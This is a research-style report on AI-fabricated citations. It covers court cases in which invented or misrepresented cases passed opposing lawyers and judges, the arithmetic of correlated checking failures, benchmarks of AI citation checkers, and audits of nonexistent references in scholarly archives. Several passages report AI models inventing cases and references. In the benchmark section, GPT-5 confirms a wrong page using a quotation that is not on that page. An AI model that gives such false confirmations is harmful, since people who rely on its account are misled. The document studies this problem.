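The opponents who missed errors in *Noland*, *Nuvola*, *Dec* and *Landberg* all won those rulings. This fits the idea that lawyers who expect to win check less, but it is weak evidence, because a side that needs invented cases probably had a poor argument already. The Minnesota lawyer's explanation is better evidence, though it comes from one person.

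### When both sides cite invented cases

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, and Judge Aycock's court found them all. The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued its *Order to Show Cause* (2025) "on its own initiative" after it could not locate four cases in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. According to the court's *Sanctions Order* (2026), all four lawyers first learned from the earlier order that their own filings contained invented cases, so neither side had warned the other.

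Withers's lawyers were responding to a brief in which the city cited an invented case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*, so they had a reason to look it up. But the lawyer who drafted the response used an AI drafting program and did not verify the result. Lawyers who write a response themselves usually check the other side's main cases. If AI writes the response, perhaps nobody reads those cases, and both sides can then miss false citations for the same reason.

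Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the briefs but who had not checked the citations. After the court's order, Withers's local lawyer audited every filing her side had made in the Mississippi court and found more misrepresentations of law, including a fake quotation. In June 2026 Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each.

### The dispute over a duty to check

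LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) describes *Noland* as possibly the first ruling to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Joe Stephens's commentary for Bloomberg Government, *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025), goes further, treating the ruling as evidence that detection is part of professional competence. That is a lot to infer from a short passage on fees, especially since the court refused to award them partly because the fee evidence was missing.

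Existing rules provide little basis for punishing a lawyer who misses an opponent's error. Federal Rule 11 holds lawyers responsible for papers they sign or rely on. Hoffee and Berman conclude that it probably would not support sanctions against a lawyer who missed the other side's invented cases, unless the lawyer repeated them. Lawyers must report serious misconduct that they know about, but UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that they have no duty to investigate every filing.

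Some judges nevertheless expect lawyers to check their opponents' filings. Miller wrote in *Nuvola* that lawyers on both sides must complete "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side", and that the court should not be the last line of defense. Nine days after her first order in *Withers*, Aycock wrote in *Billups* that she expected all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, where about half of the cases in a brief were nonexistent or wrongly attributed to the court, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. The courts did not sanction any lawyer in these cases merely for missing an opponent's errors.

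April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, argues in the ABA Journal that lawyers owe their clients a careful reading of the cases an opponent relies on, and that anyone who does this should be able to identify the nonexistent ones. Wilkinson disagrees with her mainly about punishment, calling it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. He agrees that judges now expect more checking, and regards it as a matter of perceived competence. Dawson's argument is strongest for central cases, which opponents have other reasons to read, and weaker for the routine citations they tend to skip.

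Volokh at first thought that lawyers did not need to check every citation. He changed his mind after seeing several judges criticize lawyers who had missed an opponent's errors. He still doubts that courts will impose sanctions for this, but he now recommends running Westlaw's software on the other side's filings to avoid annoying the judge. His reasoning adds a term to the rule. If D is the expected harm to a lawyer and client when the judge may find an error they failed to flag, the lawyer should check when

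q × (V + D) > c.

For the routine citation above, with q at 2%, V at $1,000 and c at $100, D would have to exceed $4,000 to justify looking up the case by hand. A $5 bulk check is worth running even if D is zero.

The best argument for a duty is that much of the benefit goes to someone other than the client who pays. In *Noland*, the judges spent what they called excessive time trying to trace fabricated authority and researching the issues without the appellant's help. In *Nuvola*, Miller had to hear the argument without knowing that some of the cases did not exist. Neither burden counts toward the opposing client's V. But a duty would make every client pay for checks that the other side's lawyer should have made before filing. A court could instead run the software once on each brief. Clio reports that several judges in Texas and California already use a program to look for hallucinations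 in filings. If lawyers expected the court to do this, they would have even less reason to check for themselves.

Either way, looking up the cases in *Landberg* would not have exposed the ten that appeared to misrepresent the law.

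## False citations that reached court orders

If neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge looks up a false citation, it can end up in the court's order. The parties then have to obey a ruling based on invented law, and later readers have more reason to trust the citation than when only one side had cited it.

### The pet custody case

The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces two fake cases through a dispute over a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos ("Torres" in the opinion) and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with Munoz.

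Munoz's lawyer, a cousin working for free, relied on two cases that do not exist. *Marriage of Twigg* came from a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer, who called it a "watershed" ruling of the state's supreme court. Its volume and page number lead to a criminal case. *Marriage of Teegarden* has the name of a real decision about spousal support but the wrong year and citation, and AI apparently generated it. The two cases then went through these steps:

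1. Munoz's lawyer cited both in a letter refusing shared custody. Torres's lawyer did not object to them.
2. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. Torres's reply disputed her account of the facts but not the case.
3. After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner who acted as judge ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order.
4. Torres's lawyer wrote an order that cited both cases as grounds for the ruling against her own client.
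5. The court approved the order because it matched the oral ruling.
6. Torres appealed but missed a deadline, and the appeals court dismissed the case in August 2025. When he asked the judges to revive it, Munoz's lawyer cited both cases against him. The judges refused his request.
7. Torres asked again, and this time pointed out that the cases were invented.

So Torres's side noticed the problem about a year after its own lawyer had written the cases into the order. The family court checked the order, but only against what the commissioner had said at the hearing, so the check could not reveal whether the cases existed.

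Munoz's lawyer first insisted that both cases were real and supplied more publication details for *Twigg*, which were also false. She did not admit that *Twigg* was nonexistent until the appeals court demanded a copy. The judges fined her $5,000.

The judges also held that a court may not base a decision on fictional cases, yet they left the order in place. Under California's forfeiture rule, a party who could have objected in the trial court but stayed silent usually loses the right to object on appeal. The rule encourages people to report errors while they are easy to fix, and it stops them from saving an objection in case they lose. Torres's lawyer had a duty to verify the citations in anything she submitted, and the judges thought that excusing the forfeiture would excuse her breach of that duty. This gives lawyers a good reason to check the orders they draft. But Torres suffered the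 consequences of his lawyer's mistake, and the judges acknowledged that the fake cases may have affected how the family court weighed the evidence.

Eight days later, the judges added a passage to one of the ruling's footnotes, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints. California's standard on verifying AI output appears to cover only judges who use AI or whose staff do. In the new passage, the court wrote that it is equally important for judges who use no AI to verify the citations in orders that lawyers draft for them.

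### A Georgia divorce and a shared fake case

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a ruling of Georgia's Court of Appeals, describes a similar failure with a different outcome. A husband obtained a divorce after publishing a notice of the case instead of having the papers delivered to his wife. When she asked the trial court to reopen the case, his lawyer's response cited seven cases that do not appear to exist, and two of them reappeared in the order denying her request. According to the order, the same lawyer prepared it, but the appeals judges made no finding about how the fake cases got in.

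The wife pointed out both cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven to nonexistent cases and four to real but irrelevant ones. The judges canceled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The two outcomes probably differed largely because Torres's own lawyer had written the order he challenged, while the wife's lawyer had not written the one she challenged.

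In both instances, the person who noticed the false citation had just lost. An opponent who expects to win may gain little from finding an invented case in a brief, but finding one in an order gives the loser grounds for an appeal, a reason to check that the winner lacks.

In *Creditors Adjustment Bureau v. All Season Power*, a federal case in California, the plaintiff's own lawyer reported false citations before the opponent or the judge noticed them. *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions* (Volokh, 2026) quotes the court's February 2026 order. After both sides had filed their briefs, the lawyer told the court that the plaintiff's brief contained one nonexistent case and three invented quotations from real cases, apparently because of AI research. The defendant's lawyer then admitted citing the same nonexistent case in reply, but denied using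 AI. The judge concluded that the defense had simply followed the plaintiff's citation.

The plaintiff's correction arrived before the court ruled. Without it, the judge would have had less reason than usual to look up the case, because both sides had treated it as real.

### Errors in judges' own rulings

Judges and their staff also make these errors. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned two federal judges about false statements in their rulings. The committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* credits defendants' lawyers with spotting the errors in both. This is broadly right, but lawyers in another lawsuit and a news outlet also noticed some of them.

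On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, CorMedix's lawyer wrote a letter on 22 July listing three cases whose outcomes the ruling misstated, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and two quotations that the ruling wrongly attributed to the defendants. An excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) shows that lawyers had already raised these and related problems in a lawsuit against another company, Outlook Therapeutics.

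This was apparently the lawsuit the ABA Journal describes, in which shareholders had cited Neals's ruling as authority and the company's lawyers pointed out some of its errors. If so, the first people to notice the errors may have been lawyers from outside the CorMedix case who needed to discredit the ruling.

Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the letter. Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT against his instructions, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks. In August he issued a new opinion, again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit.

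Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in July 2025. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were not in the case, quoted phrases that the law does not contain and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the court record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. They could probably recognize many of the errors without research, since they knew who was suing the state and what its law said. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that the draft had not gone through the usual review.

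Wingate replaced the order, but the new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, an appeals court decision that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. The Fifth Circuit's judges did not rule until October 2026, when they canceled Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that they called it "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original order, because Wingate had removed it from public view. Neals had removed his faulty ruling too. Wingate and Neals both said they wanted to keep people from citing the drafts, which is a reasonable concern, but removing them also makes such errors harder to count.

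We know about all these cases only because someone eventually noticed the error. They show that a false citation can get past both sides and the judge, but not how often. If the loser does not appeal and nobody looks up the citation later, it stays in the order and no database includes it. To estimate the number of such orders, someone would have to audit a random sample of court orders.

### Why several checks fail together

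A false citation in an order has usually gotten past several people who could have looked it up, partly because each assumes another has checked. Munoz's lawyer told the appeals court she had believed the citations in the family court's official record "had already been vetted". She also thought it was her job to defend the order as written.

People also copy text from one document to the next. *Twigg* went from a Reddit article into a declaration, a court order and then filings on appeal. Mixon, in *Citation Laundering*, uses that phrase for the way fake cases gain legitimacy as they pass through real legal documents. A court order is a better reason than a Reddit article to believe a case exists only if someone looked the case up along the way, and nobody had looked up *Twigg*.

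The third reason is that checkers tend to skip the same uncontroversial points. Munoz's side cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* for the idea that a court should consider the well-being and stability of the people involved, which sounds too reasonable to need checking. People tend to check citations that look odd or support an unusual claim, as the ABA Journal reported lawyers did in the past. This is a sensible way for one person to save time, but if everyone does it, the other citations go unchecked.

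### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose that three people check a set of documents containing 1,000 false citations, and each catches 70% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the share that all three miss is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%,

or 27 citations.

Now suppose that all three skip the same 20% of the citations because they look routine, and that each still catches 70% overall. They must then be catching 700 of the 800 that they don't skip, or 87.5%, and missing 12.5%. If their misses among those 800 are unrelated, the share that all three miss is

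0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%.

That is about 202 citations instead of 27. Almost all of them are among the 200 that nobody looked at.

In general, if k people each catch a share r of the errors and all skip the same share b, the share that everyone misses is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − r / (1 − b))^k.

Adding more people shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below b. The table uses r = 70% and b = 20%.

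| Number of checkers | Missed by all, unrelated misses | Missed by all, same 20% skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |

An experiment with planted errors would reveal the problem. Testing each person alone would not, because everyone catches 70% in both columns. Comparing two people's lists would not either, because the fish-counting method leaves out the 200 errors that both people skip and therefore gives a total of 800.

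When checkers rely on one another, they can let through as many false citations as when they all skip the same ones. If the three people check less carefully because they know about the others, and each catches only 33% of false citations, together they miss about 30% (0.67³), even if their misses are unrelated. One person working alone who catches 70% would do just as well.

A checker with different habits helps much more than another with the same ones. In the example where everyone skips the same 20%, a fourth person like the first three would reduce the number of false citations missed from 202 to 200. Someone who checked a random 30% of the citations and recognized every false one among them would reduce it to about 141, despite catching fewer than half as many errors as any of the others.

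Wingate's new rules make both kinds of change. A second law clerk must now review every draft, and staff must attach a printout of every cited case from the legal database Westlaw. The second clerk may well skip the same routine citations as the first. Printing every case forces someone to look up the routine ones too, which should expose a case like *Cousins*. But someone would also have to read the printouts to catch a real case with a misstated outcome, like the three in Neals's ruling.

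## Real sources misquoted or misrepresented

Looking up a citation only establishes that the source exists. To find out whether the source supports a claim, a checker has to obtain the text, find the relevant passage and judge whether the citing author has represented it accurately.

In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, a defendant's lawyer wrote that a 2007 state ruling, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, required plaintiffs to show the "precise defamatory content and origin" of a statement. The ruling is real, but Liu and colleagues found that it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. A reader can confirm a claim like this by finding one passage that supports it, but has to read the whole decision to be sure the claim is false.

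Getting the text can also be expensive. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defense. One, a lawyer without the support of an office, could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database that came with state bar membership. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single query. Canada has a free public database with nearly all court decisions since 2001, so judges there can expect even people without lawyers to look up a case.

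Software has made it easy to look up sources, but people still need to read them. In April 2026, the Oregon judges in *Williams v. Honl* wrote that generating a brief with AI and then simply cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law" (quoted in Berman, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*).

### How many planted errors AI checkers find

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models can take over some of this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements in which older AI models had described what a case decided. They checked these in Westlaw and found that 258 were wrong. The 1,300 texts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error, and the researchers tested the models on 390 of the texts.

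The models worked as agents that could take many steps on their own. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, then open and read a decision. Five of them had up to 30 steps per excerpt and kept a running list of the citations they had verified. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Code, used its own software with similar search tools. The table gives each model's catch rate (also called recall) and its precision, the share of its flags that were right.

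| Model | Catch rate | Precision | Catch rate without search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 35.1% |

The catch rate also varied a great deal between the five kinds of error in the test.

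| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Made-up law report and random numbers | 100% | 93.5% | 58–100% |
| Wrong case name | Name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% | 49–100% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% | 19–51% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31–79% |
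| Misrepresented content | Altered statement of the ruling, or an older model's wrong one | 83.2% | 66.4% | 46–60% |

Machines can detect misrepresentation, since the GPT-5 agent caught five in six of the misrepresented rulings and nearly all the misquotations. It did by far its worst on page numbers, and much of the reason is that the official page numbers for many cases are only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which are locked databases. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The GPT-5 agent also ran out of steps before it reached 37% of the errors it missed, partly because it kept repeating failed searches. A higher step limit would probably help.

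Inaccessible databases also cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents searched elsewhere before flagging a citation, for example by looking for a later ruling that cited the same case.

### What false alarms cost

Someone has to check every flag. In a set of briefs with 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 207 flags (84.4 ÷ 0.408), of which 84 would be right. If each flag took 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 52 hours, or 37 minutes for each error found. Claude Code would raise about 83 flags, of which 63 would be right, and checking them would take 21 hours, or 20 minutes per error. The GPT-5 agent would find 22 more errors, but checking its flags would take 31 more hours, or about 86 minutes for each additional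 error. A person who learns that three flags in five are false may also stop taking them seriously.

A few flags that first looked like false alarms turned out to be right. They led Liu and colleagues to more than ten small mistakes that humans had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a law report instead of 276, and the researchers added these to the list of errors.

### Planted and natural errors

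The planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones in some ways. The made-up cases were cited to law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a citation that looks ordinary. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. An agent that runs out of steps on a short excerpt would do worse on a full brief. Liu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

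Other planted errors may be harder to catch than natural ones. A human reader could easily overlook a single word replaced by a synonym in a quotation, but AI models often invent the whole sentence. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example of a real filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* as stating that "the duty to supervise is nondelegable". The case exists and the citation is accurate, but the quotation appears nowhere in the decision. Natural errors also often occur together, so finding one can lead to others.

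### Invented cases across model generations

Liu and colleagues also measured how often AI models invent cases. They collected real filings that contained invented cases, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers counted a citation as false if it matched no real case or had the wrong case name.

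The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures exclude real cases that the models misrepresented. Newer models also cite lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited elsewhere more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

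How often newer models invent citations now seems to depend heavily on whether they look things up. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes. Even from memory, the best models almost never cited a nonexistent section, while a smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented 14.9% of the sections it cited. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no sections or almost none, but some small models that rarely or never used the tool still invented around a fifth of their citations. The best models may still invent some American cases, because American case law is much larger than a statute book, which is a closed list of sections.

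Models can do much worse on scientific references. When Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to generate research citations for *GhostCite*, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them.

### Checking support when the text is available

Two other tests gave the models the cited text, so locked databases could not affect the results. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York appeal decisions, each with a one-line claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 97% of the 3,396 claims, and five of the other six were right on at least 90%. Gemini 3 Flash had helped to prepare the test and apparently wrote the claims, which may have given it an advantage.

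The models caught contradictions more often than missing support. Across all seven, they accepted 4% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15% of those it did not address. The lawyer's claim about *Blackwell* was one the decision did not address.

Only eight claims fooled all seven models, but if the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been far below one. Demir and Canbaz found that models often relied on background legal knowledge. For example, one decision cited a traffic statute only by number, while the claim described the offense as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Demir and Canbaz labeled the claim unsupported because those words were not in the decision, but at least six models accepted it. Many lawyers would probably accept it too, so some of these shared misses may reflect a strict answer key.

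Verma's test was harder. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs and planted errors by changing either the cited case or just the page number. He gave 14 model configurations each paragraph containing a citation, along with the cited text, and asked whether the citation supported the claim. For citations with a page number, the models saw only that page.

| Citation | Court opinions | Briefs |
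|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case: caught | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document: caught | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Right case, wrong page: caught | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Correct citation: wrongly rejected | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The models' most common mistake was to accept a page because it came from a case on the right topic. In one example, a court opinion quoted a securities ruling about the need to read statements in context, and Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371. Page 371 describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a quotation that is not on the page. It gave this kind of false confirmation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads the model's explanation instead of the page would have no reason to doubt the citation.

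Verma's results suggest that better access to page numbers would not fully solve the problem that Liu and colleagues found. But when Verma told the models to confirm that the quoted words were on the page, GPT-5 caught 69% of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, up from 56%. It also rejected more of the correct citations, 17% instead of 12%.

A wrong page number is also a milder error than a misrepresented ruling, since the case may well support the claim on another page. The errors most like *Blackwell* are probably those where one case was replaced with another from the same document, and the models caught 74% to 93% of them. Some of the citations they seemed to miss may not have been wrong. Three legal analysts judged a small sample of the citations, and their answers agreed with Verma's labels only 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

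### When an imprecise checker is still useful

A model's precision depends on how common errors are. Let q be the share of citations that are wrong, r the catch rate and f the share of correct citations that the model rejects. Then

precision = (q × r) / (q × r + (1 − q) × f).

On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of wrong pages and rejected 14.4% of correct citations. If it did equally well on other unsupported citations, it would flag about 18 citations in a brief with 100, five of them unsupported. About four of those flags, or 23%, would be correct. If only one citation in 200 were unsupported, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

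Even a 23% chance of error can justify reading a case. In the earlier example, reading a case cost the opposing lawyer $100, and exposing an error in a routine citation was worth $1,000. At a 5% chance of error, the expected gain is $50, so the lawyer skips the citation. If the model flags it, the expected gain rises to $230 and the lawyer reads the case. But if only one citation in 200 is wrong, a flag raises the expected gain to just $28, and the lawyer still skips it.

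### How common unsupported citations are

In medicine, authors often misrepresented their sources long before language models existed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. An estimated 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, a paper referred to 42 patients when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some citations of a review article instead of the original study, which is a milder fault.

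The citations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not improve over that time. Studies found very different rates, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but most found errors in over 10% of citations. Most of the citations came from peer-reviewed articles, so their errors remained after review. Nobody knows how many other errors the reviewers caught, so the figures do not give a catch rate.

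No comparable audit seems to exist for papers written since then, and the old rate may no longer apply. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Instead of auditing papers, researchers have checked the citations in AI models' own answers.

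*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher partly because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements has an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

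In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, almost all the cited papers existed. An AI judge rated 37.4% of them as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second AI judge put the unsupportive share at 10.6%. Both shares are above the 8.0% rate of serious errors in medical papers, but the comparison is rough because the judges read only titles and abstracts and could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. The agents' answers were also unedited, while authors, reviewers and editors had a chance to correct the medical papers before publication.

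Demir cites older tests in which commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of legal queries and general-purpose models on at least 58%. There seems to be no estimate of how often lawyers misrepresented cases before AI, so it is hard to tell how much worse the problem has become.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real papers are a more important problem in science than nonexistent references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he calls the nonexistent references in that analysis the "tip of the iceberg".

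The available numbers suggest he is right that misrepresentation is more common than fabrication. In the older studies, about one in 12 medical citations was seriously wrong, while the analysis he was discussing found only about one fabricated reference in 22,000. That analysis probably missed some fabricated references, but not enough to explain such a large difference. However, the older studies mostly describe human errors, so they don't show that AI has made misrepresentation more common.

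Hosseini also told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect" such citations. This now seems too pessimistic about inaccurate citations, since AI models catch many of them when they can read the source. Biased and incomplete citations are harder to detect, because a checker who reads only the cited papers won't learn which contrary studies the author left out.

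## Peer review and references that do not exist

A nonexistent reference should be easier to catch than a misrepresented source, especially in a research paper, which lists all its references in one place. Yet authors publish thousands of references to nonexistent works every month, many of them in peer-reviewed journals.

### Why reviewers skip the reference list

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it usually asks a few researchers in the same field to judge whether the methods are sound, the results correct and the ideas new. Most reviewers are unpaid, and in some fields the number of papers is growing quickly. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

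Few reviewers check the reference list carefully. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about their work as reviewers. Of those 30, 77% said they do not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 91.5% hold authors mainly responsible for correct citations and 3% hold reviewers responsible. When they find a suspicious reference, 44% check it privately or ignore it, so an error that someone notices may still go unreported. The survey is small, but its results fit what auditors have found in published papers.

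Each lookup is quick, but there are many of them and most find no problem. Xu and colleagues also audited eight AI and security conferences, and found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 62 papers to find one with an invalid reference. If each paper has 40 references and each reference takes a minute to look up, that would take 41 hours, and the reviewer would gain almost nothing from finding it.

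Spot checks help only a little. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake and three reviewers each look up five at random, the chance that any of them finds it is 33%. Real reviewers probably do worse, because they tend to check works they know, which exist, and may take an invented title for a paper they haven't read.

### How Zhao and colleagues counted nonexistent references

The largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold mainly preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central (PMC), holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

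The researchers narrowed down the references in four steps:

1. They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used an AI model to remove entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
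4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or several papers that cited the same title.

Some of the references that remained were real, because databases lack some works and software garbles some titles. The researchers therefore did not try to decide which individual references were fake. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and attributed the increase since then to AI:

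nonexistent share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 6 references in 1,000 were unmatched before and 10 are now, the estimate is 4 in 1,000, although nobody knows which 4 of the 10 they are. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers used a regression instead of a simple subtraction.)

It is necessary to subtract a baseline because untraceable references existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 security paper, which cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of a conference's 2021 proceedings. They searched the proceedings and found no such paper.

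The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data. The PMC sample is a tenth of the archive's recent papers, but the monthly number for PMC covers the whole archive.

| Archive | Papers examined | References examined | Nonexistent share | Nonexistent references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
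| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (biomedicine) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025.

This estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else changed the unmatched share after 2022. It is too high if authors also began to cite more works that databases lack, and too low if AI tools reduced ordinary typing errors. AI is very probably the main cause, because the rate is higher in arXiv subfields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers show the same pattern. The method also does not count real titles with invented authors, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues consider their number a lower bound.

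Other methods give much lower numbers. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a count of fabricated references that rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The PMC articles that Zhao and colleagues examined have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The two counts may cover different papers, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. A count of references classed as fabricated leaves out doubtful ones, whereas the excess includes everything that stopped matching. The true number for biomedicine may well lie between the two, and both methods show a steep rise.

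The fake references are also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Reviewers therefore seldom see a list that is obviously fake. Papers with one or a few authors have higher rates than those with large teams. Perhaps coauthors catch some fakes before submission, though people who work alone may also rely more on AI.

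### How many survive moderation and journal review

Zhao and colleagues measured how many nonexistent references survive two kinds of checking. The first is moderation at arXiv, where volunteers, helped by software, screen submissions before they are posted. The researchers obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were nonexistent, several times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accepted far more manuscripts than they rejected, so an estimated 78.8% of all nonexistent references passed moderation.

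Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so it would be misleading to call the other 21.2% a catch rate for fake references. They mostly seem to have stopped these references by rejecting weak manuscripts for other reasons. They also have increasingly little time for each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each person can submit.

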